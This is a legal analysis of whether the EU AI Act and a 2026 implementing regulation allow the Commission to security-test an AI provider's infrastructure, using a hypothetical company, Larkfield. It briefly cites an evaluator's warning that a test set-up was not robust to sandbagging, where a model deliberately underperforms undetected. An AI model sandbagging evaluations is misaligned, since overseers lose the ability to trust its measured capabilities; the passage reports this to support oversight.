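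Much of the wording favours the narrow reading. Article 2 is titled "Access to general-purpose AI models", and Article 2(4) describes what the Commission must be able to reach as elements of the model. The weights are clearly an element of the model and the code that runs it may be, but a door lock in a data centre is not. The minimum requirements for speed and capacity would also be useful for running the model, but not for checking a list of accounts. Most of the other items in Article 2(2) are also ways of gaining deeper access to the model.

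The most detailed public argument for infrastructure access also relies on the narrow reading. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed access to weights and infrastructure because tests through an API can miss systemic risks. His example was an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR had warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately performed badly without METR noticing. This is a good reason to look inside a model, but it has nothing to do with whether a thief could steal one, so Uuk's support for the clause is not support for security testing.

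The first argument for the wide reading is that Article 2(2) ties access to the objectives of the evaluation, which may include assessing whether the provider complies with the Act. If the doubt concerns how Larkfield protects its infrastructure, the most appropriate access is to the infrastructure itself, and running the model would be pointless. Article 2(4) refers to the same objectives, so it can also support the wide reading.

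The list gives the wide reading some further support. Article 2(2) expressly includes hosting infrastructure, although a server is not an element of a model. This suggests that the Commission did not mean to confine access to the model's own parts. But the wording also fits the narrow reading, since the server may be on the list only because the evaluator has to go through it to reach the model.

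The EU courts consider a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording. Purpose favours the Commission, because on the narrow reading it could enforce part of the cybersecurity duty only by reading documents. That would be awkward but hardly absurd, since the Commission already checks some duties this way and Article 91 lets it request very detailed records. Context favours the provider, because the power to evaluate models contrasts with the Omnibus's inspection power for AI systems.

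The narrow reading is somewhat better if we consider only the implementing regulation's wording. The wide reading becomes much more plausible when the Commission relies on the compliance ground and cites the infrastructure part of Article 55(1)(d) in its decision. If the Commission relied only on the systemic-risk ground, it would have to explain why theft is a source of the risk before a server could be relevant.

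### Looking at permissions through access to the weights

The Commission might be able to avoid part of this dispute. The list includes weights separately, and they are part of the model under any interpretation. An access decision could require Larkfield to show the weights where it normally keeps them, through the same kind of account that its administrators use. An evaluator who opens the folder that way would probably also see who else can open it. The Commission would then learn about a small but important part of Larkfield's security without relying on the infrastructure clause.

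Larkfield would instead offer to let the evaluator study a copy of the weights on an isolated machine. If the Commission's stated purpose is to learn what the model can do, it would find this hard to refuse, because the copy behaves exactly like the original. The Commission could insist on the original only by admitting that it wants to know how Larkfield protects the original, and it would then have to defend the wide reading of "access" after all.

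The reference to employees raises a similar issue. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners called employee-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". The complaint is fair if the aim is to study models, because a company that lets every engineer open everything would have to give the Commission more access than a careful competitor would. In a study of security, though, the inconsistency is informative. If Larkfield has to create an account with an ordinary engineer's rights, and that account can read the master weights, the Commission has learned something that Larkfield's written policy might not show.

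Testing with an employee-level account, however, shows what one type of employee can do, but not whether Larkfield closed the accounts of people who left. To find the contractor's account, the evaluator would need an administrator's view of the whole store or a list exported from it.

### The industry's textual objections

CCIA Europe's main objection is that the long list in the draft contrasts sharply with the few words of Article 92(3). The contrast is real but proves little, because an implementing regulation exists to fill in open phrases such as "further appropriate technical means and tools". The Act also names source code, which is among the things software companies guard most closely, so its drafters cannot have been thinking only of mild forms of access.

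CCIA Europe has a better point about what the Commission may access. The phrase, however open, describes only the means of getting access to the model, so adding more means does not make a storage system a model. The Commission's best reply is that access serves an evaluation, and an evaluation may assess compliance with a duty that expressly covers infrastructure. This reply relies on the Act as a whole rather than on Article 92(3) alone.

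The demand that the Commission try APIs before other methods has little basis in the text. Article 92(3) joins the two with "or" and does not rank them. The condition that information be insufficient limits when the Commission may evaluate a model, not which method of access it must try first. CCIA Europe also cites Article 78(2), which limits the authorities to data strictly necessary for exercising their powers. This limit applies even if the Commission leaves it out of Article 2, but it restricts how much the Commission may take in a particular case and does not exclude infrastructure as a category. For Larkfield, it might mean handing over the list of accounts that can read the released model, without the names of customers whose data is on the same machines.

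BSA argues that the words "the general-purpose AI model concerned" do not cover third-party infrastructure, and that a provider often has no contractual or legal authority to open such infrastructure to the Commission. A single model may run on several cloud platforms at once. If the provider has published the weights, thousands of independent companies may be running the model, and the provider may no longer host it. BSA asks which of these machines the clause covers.

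An access decision can partly settle whether access includes the systems that store a model's weights. The decision must specify the components and conditions of access, so it should name the systems that the Commission wants to see. A decision that asked only for "the hosting infrastructure" would be vulnerable to challenge because it would not be specific enough. The question mostly does not arise in security tests of models with published weights, because there is no point in checking whether someone could steal a file that anyone may download.

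BSA is right, though, that the regulation provides no way to deal with an unwilling cloud company. Article 92(5) requires the model's provider to respond, but not a company that only rents out machines. BSA proposed a separate mechanism for the Commission to approach hosting companies directly, but the Commission did not adopt one.

### Frankfurt, Oregon and the backups

Larkfield's servers in Frankfurt fit the clause most easily because they run the released model for customers, and so host it in any sense of the word. An evaluator may use them to examine the model on the narrow reading, and may also check how Larkfield has secured them on the wide one.

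The difficulty in Frankfurt is that Larkfield rents the machines. It controls its accounts, its encryption keys and the software it installs, and it can show all of these to the Commission. The cloud company controls the building, the hardware and its own staff. Employee-level access marks the boundary quite well, because Larkfield can grant only the rights that its own employees have.

The words "or other constraints" in Article 2(2) may require Larkfield to do more. A clause in its rental contract that forbids outsiders to use its accounts is arguably such a constraint, so Larkfield might have to ask the cloud company to waive it. If Larkfield makes a serious effort and the cloud company still refuses, a fine would be hard to justify, because the Act punishes only intentional or negligent failures. A provider that signed a contract to keep the Commission out would be in a weaker position.

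The Commission would still learn most of what it needs to know about stolen passwords and forgotten accounts in Frankfurt, because Larkfield manages its own passwords and accounts there. It would learn much less about guards, doors and hardware. This is slightly perverse, because Article 55 expressly mentions *physical* infrastructure, which is what a provider that rents its machines is least able to show.

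The Oregon store raises the opposite problem. Larkfield owns it, so nobody else's permission is necessary, but it serves no users, so it may not be "used for hosting" the model. AI engineers often use "hosting" to mean running a model so that others can send it requests, which the store doesn't do. In general computing, the word also covers keeping files on a server. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses this broader sense when it describes hosting as the storage of information that a user provides. That definition helps the Commission but isn't decisive, because it belongs to another law and concerns other people's information.

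In Oregon, the choice between the narrow and wide readings matters more than the meaning of one word. On the narrow reading, the Commission rarely needs the store, because there are working copies of the same weights in Frankfurt. It might need a file from Oregon if Larkfield kept an earlier version of the model there, such as one from before it was trained to refuse dangerous requests. Uuk asked the Commission to clarify that its powers cover versions without safety measures. But Larkfield could send such a file to a test machine without giving anyone access to the store.

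On the wide reading, Oregon is the most important place to look, because the master copy and the contractor's account are both there. A stolen copy is equally useful to a thief whether it comes from the store or from a server that customers use. If the store were excluded because it serves no customers, the provider could protect only the customer servers, leave the master copy behind a weak password, and keep the Commission from examining that weakness.

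Even if "hosting" does not cover the systems that store the weights, the Commission could still argue for access to them. The items in Article 2(2) are examples, so access to something not listed is possible if it is appropriate to the evaluation. Without an express mention to rely on, the Commission would have to justify access directly from Articles 55 and 92.

If Larkfield keeps an online backup with another storage company, Larkfield also hosts the weights there in the broad sense, and the limits of its contract apply as they do in Frankfurt. A disconnected disk in a safe is harder to call hosting infrastructure, although the weights on it are still part of the model. The Commission could ask for the disk to get the weights, but checking who has the key to the safe would again require the wide reading.

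The Oregon store also holds the unreleased successor to Larkfield's model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. If the successor is outside it, the Commission should write its decision so that the evaluator can see who has access to the released model without opening the successor's files. Larkfield can usually keep those files closed if the evaluator only needs a list of accounts, but this is much harder if the evaluator has administrator rights over the whole store.

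### What an implementing act may add

All of these arguments hold only if the Commission was entitled to write the infrastructure clause. When Parliament and the Council pass an EU law, they can let the Commission adopt two types of further rule. *Delegated* acts, under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), can supplement or amend the less essential parts of the law. *Implementing* acts, under Article 291, are used where the law needs uniform conditions for its implementation. They can add detail, but they cannot supplement or amend the law.

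In Article 92(6), Parliament and the Council chose implementing acts for evaluations. The 2026 regulation also relies on Article 101(6), which concerns proceedings for fines. The committee of member states that reviews such acts supported the regulation, but that support does not protect it in court if the Commission exceeded its power.

The line between adding detail to a law and supplementing it is hard to draw. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), case C-65/13, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a dispute over EURES, a European network of employment services. The Commission had adopted an implementing decision on how the network would operate, and Parliament objected to six of the decision's articles. One opened the network to private employment agencies, although Parliament believed the underlying law covered only public bodies. Parliament argued that an implementing measure should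 carry out existing rules without adding to them.

Under the Court's two-part test, an implementing act must respect the essential general aims of the law, and it must be necessary or appropriate for implementing the law without supplementing or amending it. The ban on supplementing applies even to non-essential points. The Court nevertheless dismissed Parliament's action and left all six articles in place. The Commission may therefore add quite a lot, including new participants in a network, if the Court accepts that the additions specify in more detail what the law already provides.

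*Parliament v Council*, case C-355/10, is less favourable to the Commission. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border controls, provided for surveillance to stop people crossing illegally and to apprehend those who did. In 2010 the Council adopted more detailed rules for operations at sea, which allowed border guards to stop, board, search and seize ships, and to take the people on board to another country.

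The Court of Justice of the EU annulled these rules in September 2012. It held that only the legislature can adopt the essential rules on a subject, including those that require political choices. It also held that judges use objective factors to decide which rules are essential. The Code stated that guards should apprehend people, but it contained no rules on what they could do to a person or a ship. Giving guards enforcement powers required political choices and could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved.

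The Council acted under an older procedure that allowed it to supplement non-essential parts of the Code. The 2026 regulation can do less because, as an implementing act, it may not supplement the Act at all.

### Whether the infrastructure clause goes too far

If the clause is read narrowly, it should easily withstand a legal challenge. Article 92(3) already allows access to a model through "further appropriate technical means". A server that runs the model is an obvious example, and naming it helps providers and officials know what to expect. The clause serves the aim of evaluating models, and the access is still to the model, as the Act describes.

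The wide reading is easier to challenge. BSA questioned the legal basis for several items on the draft list. CCIA Europe argued explicitly that an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act's powers, although it was objecting to a different provision, which lets the Commission order urgent interim measures. The Commission kept that provision too. Critics could likewise argue that the infrastructure clause would turn a power to examine a model into a power to examine a company's systems, which Parliament and the Council never voted for.

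The borders case strengthens this argument. Apprehending people was an aim of the Code, but the Court did not accept that this aim implied every measure that might help achieve it. A provider can make the same point about the Act. Article 55 requires secure infrastructure, and Article 92 aims to check compliance, but neither contains a rule on examining infrastructure. The inspection power for AI systems, by contrast, is in the legislation itself.

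The Commission can point to important differences. The Code contained no rules on measures against ships or people, whereas Article 92 gives the Commission a power to demand access and sets out how to request it, and refusal can lead to a fine. The legislature also chose which duties the Commission would enforce, and one of them expressly covers infrastructure. The technical method the Commission uses to check compliance with that duty looks more like a detail. It is also much less intrusive for an administrator to show an official a list of accounts than for border guards to seize a person's ship.

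That last difference depends on the test. The argument that the Commission has only added detail is fairly good for a test that gives the evaluator a read-only view of who can open the weight files. It gets weaker as the evaluator takes control of live systems, accesses other companies' machines or enters buildings.

A court may never need to annul the clause. Where they can, the EU courts interpret an implementing regulation to be consistent with the law it is based on. If they decided that Article 92 covers only the model, they could keep the clause and interpret it just as narrowly. Larkfield could raise the issue when challenging an access decision, even if it had not challenged the regulation when the Commission published it.

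The clause therefore cannot justify security testing by itself, because it cannot give the Commission a power that Article 92 does not. If Article 92 does let the Commission examine infrastructure, the clause confirms this and makes it harder for providers to say that the request surprised them. In an access decision for Oregon, the Commission would be safest relying mainly on the duty to protect infrastructure and the power to assess compliance, naming the store and the released model, and asking to see who can reach the weights. It could then cite the word "infrastructure" in its own regulation as support.

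## Whether a right of access allows an attempted break-in

Suppose the Commission wins the argument over infrastructure and may examine the Oregon store as well as the model. An official could then ask a Larkfield administrator for the list of accounts and find the former contractor on it. But the right to examine the store does not necessarily allow the official to try to guess the contractor's password.

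### Being let in and breaking in

Article 92(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider's representatives to "provide the access requested". A penetration test, by contrast, checks whether the provider can keep an intruder out. If Larkfield hands over a working password, the evaluator learns nothing about how hard it would be to get in without one.

The word "access" is therefore weak support for a break-in, but the Commission can also rely on the word "evaluation". Article 92(1) authorises evaluations, and access is only a means of carrying them out. The Act does not define "evaluation", but the evaluations that providers must carry out under Article 55(1)(a) include adversarial testing, so the term can cover a deliberate attempt to make something fail.

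However, both articles refer to the model. Tricking Larkfield's model into writing malicious software is clearly adversarial testing of the model, while guessing a contractor's password tests the company. The Commission would have to read both "evaluation" and "access" broadly to justify guessing the password.

### Tests that start from granted access

Some useful attacks do not require the tester to break in first. In an assumed-breach test, the company gives the tester an ordinary employee's account, and the tester uses it as an attacker who had stolen it would. This kind of test fits the 2026 implementing regulation well, because the Commission may ask for every level of access that employees have.

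At Larkfield, the evaluator might receive a junior engineer's account, try to open the master weights, and then try to send a large dummy file to a machine outside the company. If both attempts succeed and nobody at Larkfield questions them, the Commission has learned a lot about the company's security without breaking in.

The difficulty comes if the weight store refuses the junior engineer's account and the evaluator then exploits a flaw in the server's software to gain administrator rights. The evaluator is then taking access that Larkfield did not give. The Commission could ask Larkfield for an administrator's account instead, but that would not show whether a junior engineer could have obtained the same rights.

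Financial regulation accepts a similar shortcut. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how banks and other financial firms must run simulated attacks on themselves. If the testers get stuck, the firm may give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can try the next stage. A test can therefore skip a stage and still be worth doing. However, the rules allow leg-ups only when there is no reasonable alternative, and the supervising authority must agree to each one.

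A test that starts inside reveals little about the outer defences. It would probably miss the contractor's weak password, for example. The evaluator could find that weakness without anyone logging in, by asking for Larkfield's file of scrambled passwords and running a guessing program against it on an isolated machine. Larkfield would have good reason to insist on strict safeguards, because the file would also be very useful to a thief.

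### When the provider blocks the tester

The European Commission's implementing regulation rules out constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Suppose the Commission's expert uses the junior engineer's account to scan the Oregon store for flaws, and Larkfield's software detects the scan and suspends the account within a minute.

Larkfield has probably not broken the rule. Its software would have done the same to a thief, so the suspension is a good test result for Larkfield. It would be different if Larkfield had recognised the expert's address and blocked it for that reason, or had doubled its night shift for the week of the test, because those measures would make Larkfield look more secure than it normally is.

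The expert may still want to know what a thief who had avoided the alarm could have reached. Larkfield would probably have to restore the account, because the access decision entitles the Commission to use it. It is less clear whether Larkfield would also have to turn off the alarm and let the scan continue. The rule on constraints protects only an "appropriate" evaluation, so blocking the attack may breach the rule only if an attack can be part of such an evaluation. The rule therefore cannot settle whether the Commission may attack.

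### Switching off the logs

Article 2(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging that could "track or record the Commission's access to the general-purpose AI model", but only to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk welcomed this power in the draft because a provider that monitored the testing could adapt the model's behaviour. For example, if Larkfield saw an evaluator repeatedly asking about nerve agents, it could add a filter the same day.

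In a security test, the same order could ruin the result, because defenders rely on logs to notice intruders. Suppose the expert copies a dummy file out of the Oregon store and no alarm sounds. This is a serious finding about Larkfield if the logs were on, but if they were off, the Commission itself may have prevented the alarm.

Disabling logs does less harm if the expert only wants to know whether an account can open a file. Even then, a real thief could exploit the gap in the logs, and neither side could easily prove afterwards what the expert had done. If the store crashed that night, Larkfield might have no record showing whether the expert caused it.

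BSA objected that Article 92 provides no basis for this power and that providers need logs to verify that evaluators use their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe argued that disabling logs conflicts with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) and could breach duties that data protection, cybersecurity or financial authorities enforce.

The conflict with Article 55 looks manageable, because the Commission could hardly fine a provider for a gap it had ordered, and it can keep the gap small. The conflict with other laws is more serious, because the implementing regulation does not release a provider from duties that other authorities enforce.

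Both associations proposed ways to keep the logs running. BSA suggested a logging protocol that the Commission and the provider would agree on, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled evaluation environments. For a test of Larkfield's storage, it would be enough to keep the normal logs and tell only a few managers which entries came from the Commission. If that works, disabling the logs is unnecessary, and the Commission has no right to order it.

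The clause is also modest evidence that the Commission was thinking about tests of models when it wrote Article 2. If it had planned to check whether providers notice intruders, it would probably have distinguished logs that reveal an evaluator's questions from logs that help detect intruders.

### Inspecting and modifying the system state

The implementing regulation also lists access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It does not define "system state", which in computing usually means everything a running system holds at a given moment, such as the contents of its memory and its settings.

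BSA wanted to limit this access to inspection. It argued that Article 92 is "an evaluation power, not an intervention power", and that evaluators might otherwise alter the behaviour of a live model. The Commission kept the word "modify". The final text is clearer than the March draft, which PPC Land quoted as referring to "system state interaction with the model".

An evaluator can have ordinary reasons to modify something while testing a model. For example, the evaluator may want to reset the model's memory, remove a filter and ask the same question again to measure the filter's effect. This is still an evaluation, and the evaluator can do it on a separate copy without customers noticing. BSA's distinction between evaluating and intervening is too strict for this kind of work.

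The word "modify" helps the case for security testing a little, since it means a provider cannot reject a test merely because the test changes something. But the change has to happen during interaction with the model. An expert who plants a dummy file in the Oregon store or installs software to control a server remotely is not interacting with the model.

A test of how well Larkfield contains its model fits the wording much better. In Frankfurt, an evaluator could give the model extra tools and instruct it to try to read files outside its permitted environment. The evaluator would be interacting with the model and changing the system around it. This test would reveal less about Larkfield's defences against human intruders.

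### The case for a broad reading

To justify a break-in from outside, the Commission would have to rely mainly on the phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" in Article 92(3). A program that searches for security flaws is a technical tool in the ordinary sense, and the phrase does not limit the methods the Commission may use.

But the means and tools are only ways to reach the model, and a scanner that reports an outdated program does not give anyone access to it. A successful break-in might, but paragraph 5 requires the access to come from the provider, and this access would not.

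The Commission could also appeal to the principle of effectiveness (*effet utile*), under which EU courts prefer an interpretation that lets a provision achieve its purpose. The cybersecurity duty exists largely to protect models from attack, and the most direct way to test that protection is to attempt an attack. If officials may only review settings, they might find nothing wrong with any of Larkfield's servers and miss several small flaws that an intruder could combine to reach the weights.

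This is a serious argument, but the principle does not entitle an authority to the best conceivable method. Article 92 would remain useful without break-ins, because the Commission can still read the provider's own penetration test reports, review its configuration and run tests from accounts that the provider supplies.

The principle of effectiveness also has less force where a measure is coercive. In the borders case, the Court of Justice would not infer coercive powers from a general aim, and breaking into a company's servers against its will is coercive too. The principle therefore supports a generous reading of access that has been granted much more strongly than it supports an attack the company does not want.

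### How DORA provides for simulated attacks

Other EU laws name security tests explicitly. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for example, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its Article 25 lists tests that a firm should use where appropriate, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews, physical security reviews and penetration tests.

Article 26 adds a more demanding duty for firms that the authorities select. These firms must do "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, although an authority can ask for more or less frequent tests. Each test must be run on live systems and cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, such as processing payments. The firm proposes which functions to test, and the authority approves them.

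Despite its name, a threat-led penetration test is a red-team exercise against the whole firm, as the European Commission's delegated regulation makes clear. A small control team inside the firm manages it without telling the staff who defend the systems. The active attack should last at least twelve weeks.

Article 27 of DORA requires testers to have proven expertise, insurance against misconduct and negligence, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. A firm may use its own staff if the authority approves, but it must hire outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only outside testers.

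DORA also deals with outside suppliers. A financial firm that relies on a cloud company must take the steps needed to ensure that the cloud company takes part in the test, and the firm remains responsible for complying with the law. If the test could harm the cloud company's other customers, several financial firms can share one test. The cloud company may then hire the tester itself, under the direction of one of those firms.

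Under DORA, the financial firm arranges the attack on itself, while the authority approves the scope, follows the test and receives a summary of the findings. This weakens the comparison with Article 92 in one respect, because a company's duty to test itself differs from an authority's power to test the company. But it also makes an implied power to attack AI companies look less likely, because even when Parliament and the Council wanted attacks on live banking systems, they left it to the banks to commission them.

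### Audits and scans under NIS2

The European Union's NIS2 Directive provides a closer comparison, because it gives powers to authorities. It sets cybersecurity rules for important services such as energy, healthcare and cloud computing. Under Article 32, national authorities must have at least the following powers over "essential" entities:

- inspections on site and supervision from elsewhere, including random checks;
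- regular, targeted and ad hoc security audits;
- security scans, "where necessary with the cooperation of the entity concerned";
- requests for information, for access to data and documents, and for evidence such as audit results.

Access and testing are separate items in this list. If a right to access data included a right to scan the systems that hold it, the separate power to scan would add little. A provider can therefore argue that "access" in the AI Act should not mean more than it does in NIS2. The words "where necessary" also suggest that an authority may run some scans without the company's help, which an access power such as Article 92(3) does not provide for.

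NIS2 does not entirely support the provider's position. Article 32 does not mention penetration tests either, so an authority that wanted one would have to argue that it is part of a security audit. The Commission could similarly argue that a penetration test is part of an "evaluation". But NIS2 explicitly refers to a security audit, whereas Article 92 refers to the evaluation of a model.

### What to infer from silence

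Parliament and the Council adopted DORA and NIS2 in December 2022, about eighteen months before the AI Act, so they knew how to provide for security tests. Yet Article 92 of the AI Act mentions neither security tests nor inspections of premises.

The fact that Article 92 does not mention security tests does not prove much. It does not mention adversarial prompts or capability benchmarks either, yet the Commission can plainly use both. If the Commission could use only the methods named in the article, it could do almost nothing with the model once it had access. DORA and NIS2 do list security tests, but those laws are mainly about cybersecurity, which is only one of several subjects that an evaluation under Article 92 may concern.

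The AI Act's lack of safeguards for attempted break-ins is better evidence that it does not allow them than its lack of explicit permission. In its delegated regulation for financial firms, the European Commission warns that attacks on live systems can cause crashes and the loss or disclosure of data. Testers must therefore remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained. They may not test systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation. The Commission also restricts threat-led tests to firms for which the risk is justified.

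The 2026 implementing regulation has rules on confidentiality and the independence of experts, but no comparable rules on containing an attack or repairing the damage. An agreed scope would matter a great deal at Larkfield, because an intruder in the Oregon store could easily reach the unreleased successor. The Commission could write some of these safeguards into an access decision, which must set the conditions of access. But it is hard to believe that Parliament and the Council meant to authorise break-ins and leave every precaution to individual decisions.

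The inference is therefore strongest for attacks that can cause serious damage. It is weaker for a gentle vulnerability scan, and it hardly affects a configuration review, which an evaluator can do by reading settings. The missing safeguards and the NIS2 list together make a good case that Article 92 does not authorise a penetration test that the provider does not want.

The Commission must state the purpose of and reasons for its request, but this need not alert the staff being tested in a red-team exercise, because the request is addressed to the provider's representatives, not to every security guard and engineer. Under DORA, a few managers can know about a test while the defenders do not. The Commission could make confidentiality a condition of access, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation expressly requires Larkfield's managers to keep a test secret from their own staff.

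### When access is a crime

A tester also needs protection from criminal law. *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access an information system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. It also requires them to criminalise interfering with systems and data, which could matter if a test crashes a server. The Directive sets minimum rules, so a tester in Frankfurt would also have to check German law.

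The Directive defines "without right" as conduct that the owner or another right holder has not authorised, "or not permitted under national law". The more sensible reading is that a tester needs either the owner's authorisation or the law's permission. Read literally, the definition could require both, but then police officers with a valid warrant would also need the suspect's consent to search a computer.

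If Larkfield gives the Commission's expert an account and agrees to the test in writing, the expert acts with the right holder's authorisation, even if Larkfield agreed because the Commission threatened a fine. The offence covers access to "any part" of a system, so permission to use a junior engineer's account does not extend to logging in as the contractor. The expert infringes no security measure by opening a folder that Larkfield left unprotected, but almost certainly does so by guessing a password.

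If Larkfield refuses, the expert has to rely on the law alone. An EU regulation applies directly in the member states, so an act that Article 92 permits should also count as permitted under national law. Article 92 lets the Commission request access and requires the provider to give it, but it does not say that the Commission may take access after a refusal. The Act provides a fine for refusing. An access decision therefore probably does not give the expert a right to break in. Writing "penetration test" into the decision would not change this, because the Commission cannot authorise something that the Act does not allow.

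Recital 17 of the Directive excludes liability for people who act without criminal intent, and mentions "mandated testing", such as when a company assigns someone to test its own security. An expert appointed by the Commission does not fit that example, but the words "such as" leave room for other mandates. The recital also covers people who do not know their access was unauthorised. An expert who honestly relied on an access decision would therefore have a reasonable defence, though a careful security firm would not want to depend on it.

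The Directive's definition of a "legal person" excludes states, public bodies exercising state authority, and public international organisations. The Commission is therefore unlikely to face the liability that the Directive provides for companies, but the exclusion does not protect the individual expert who carries out the test.

### What the cloud company's consent adds

In Frankfurt, Larkfield can authorise tests of the accounts and software it controls, because the Directive accepts authorisation from a right holder of "part" of a system. It cannot authorise an attack on the cloud company's shared management software or an attempt to break into another customer's machines from the ones Larkfield rents. For those tests, the expert would need the cloud company's consent, and possibly the other customer's if the test could reach that customer's data.

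The cloud company's terms of service may also restrict penetration tests, even on rented machines. Breaking those terms could lead to a claim for damages or the closure of Larkfield's account, but under recital 17, the breach should not by itself make access criminal. The cloud company's consent therefore prevents a contractual dispute over Larkfield's part of the system and provides the legal right to test the shared parts.

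The AI Act has no counterpart to DORA's arrangements for involving suppliers. NIS2 may offer a partial alternative, because it covers cloud and data-centre companies. A German authority might be able to audit the Frankfurt cloud company, but it would be checking whether the company meets its duties under NIS2, not carrying out an evaluation for the Commission.

### Servers in the United States

Larkfield owns the servers in Oregon, so it can authorise a test there without involving a cloud company. If it refuses, the Commission is in a weaker legal position than in Frankfurt, because even if Article 92 did permit a break-in, it would do so only under EU law. The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also punishes access without authorisation. Its exception for official investigations covers American authorities, not the European Commission. An expert who broke in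 from Brussels could therefore commit an offence under American law.

DORA shows how cautious EU law can be in this situation. Article 36 allows European supervisors to inspect certain technology suppliers outside the EU, but only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority has been officially notified and does not object. If they cannot inspect, the supervisors must rely on the facts and documents they have.

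The Commission could argue that the comparison with Article 36 does not apply, because that article concerns visits to premises and a remote test would not send anyone to Oregon. But it is hard to see why breaking into a server over the internet should require less permission than visiting the building with the owner's agreement. For Oregon, the Commission would need Larkfield to authorise the test in writing, name the systems and accounts the expert may attack, and confirm that the expert may bypass their security measures.

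## Who could carry out the tests for the Commission

Even with written authorisation from Larkfield, the Commission would still need someone to run the test. Its own officials may do it, and Article 92 sets no qualifications for them. Independent experts, however, must meet criteria that Parliament and the Council wrote for a panel of AI specialists, and a good penetration tester may not meet them.

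### Whether a penetration tester is an AI expert

The criteria are in Article 68, which sets up the scientific panel. An expert must have "scientific or technical expertise in the field of AI", be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

A conventional penetration-testing firm may know a lot about network security but nothing about how language models work. Some of the tests, such as guessing a contractor's password, require no knowledge of AI. On a strict reading, the requirement for AI expertise would still exclude the firm best able to do this work, while allowing a machine-learning professor with no experience of breaking into networks.

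The European Commission's rules for choosing panel members are broader. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) accepts expertise "otherwise relevant to the effective enforcement" of the Act, and penetration testing is clearly relevant to enforcing a cybersecurity duty. But this wording applies to the panel, and an implementing regulation cannot relax a condition in the Act.

A better argument is that "the field of AI" includes the protection of AI models. Someone who secures stored model weights for a living knows how engineers move them between training and customer servers and which accounts need to read them, which is technical expertise about AI in an ordinary sense. This reading would cover a security firm that specialises in AI companies, but probably not one that usually tests supermarkets' systems.

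The Commission could avoid most of the problem by appointing a team. The 2026 implementing regulation seems to cover organisations as well as individuals, since it requires the Commission to look at an expert's ownership, management and personnel. An AI evaluation organisation could lead the team, and a security firm could carry out the intrusion. No rule settles whether every member of the team must meet the criteria, and Larkfield would argue that the people who attack its servers must.

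Officials could also lead the test themselves and hire a firm for support. The criteria cover experts who "carry out evaluations" for the Commission, and a firm that only lends an official a scanning program arguably does not do that. But if the firm's staff attacked the Oregon store while officials watched, the firm would be carrying out the evaluation, even if its work were labelled "support".

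### How the Commission chooses an expert

Under Article 4 of the European Commission's 2026 implementing regulation, the usual route is a public call for expressions of interest, which sets out the selection criteria. The Commission may keep a standing list of suitable applicants and pick from it without a new selection. This would work well for security tests, because the Commission could require penetration-testing experience in the call, and a list would save time when it hears that a contractor's account is still open. The Commission may also buy the service through public procurement under the EU's budget rules.

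The Commission's quickest option is to appoint members of the scientific panel directly, but this suits security testing poorly because members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities. One member could review the settings of Larkfield's store but could hardly run a three-month red-team exercise alone.

CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments because the panel also alerts the AI Office to systemic risks. A member could vote for an alert about Larkfield's model and then evaluate it. CCIA Europe also argued that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations. That argument is weak, because Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel.

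The worry about impartiality is more reasonable, and the rules only partly address it. When the Commission appoints a panel member as an evaluator, it must check whether the appointment could bias the member's current work for the panel. If so, another member takes over that work. The rules do not provide for the opposite case, in which work for the panel biases the evaluation, so Larkfield would have to rely on the general requirement that experts be objective.

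### Security firms that work for AI companies

The Commission will probably find it harder to find independent testers than expert ones. Penetration testers are paid by the companies whose defences they test, and the Code of Practice recommends that providers commission outside security reviews. The firms with the most relevant experience are therefore likely to have AI companies as clients.

Article 3 lists what the Commission must take into account when it assesses an expert's independence:

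- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months.

The expert must also declare any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

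Suppose the Commission plans to evaluate Larkfield's model in January 2027 and is considering two security firms, Alder and Birch. Alder tested Larkfield's Frankfurt servers in February 2026. Birch has never worked for Larkfield but has a current contract with its main competitor. The Commission must look back at least 12 months, so it must consider both contracts and may also consider older ones.

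Neither firm's contract automatically excludes it. Article 68(2) requires independence, so the Commission could appoint Alder only if it concluded that the firm was independent despite its contract. Alder looks like a poor choice, because a serious finding might show that its own February test missed something. Birch has no past work to defend, but its client would welcome a bad report on Larkfield.

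The words "any provider" are also a problem because they cover providers of AI *systems*. These include a company that sells hospitals an AI tool for sorting patients, and a security firm that sells its own AI-based intrusion detector. Read literally, the Act would exclude the security firm from every evaluation, because the firm is itself a provider and so fails the independence requirement.

The Commission will probably ask instead whether a particular tie could influence the evaluation. The rules for panel members take that approach by forbidding contracts with providers that "could affect their independence". This reading is sensible, and without it the Commission would struggle to find any large security firm to appoint. A provider that wanted to delay a test could still cite the Act's stricter wording.

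### How strict the independence rules should be

Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, considered the draft's independence rules weaker than those of comparable EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare interests from the previous five years. The draft also omitted ties such as research funding and access to a provider's computers.

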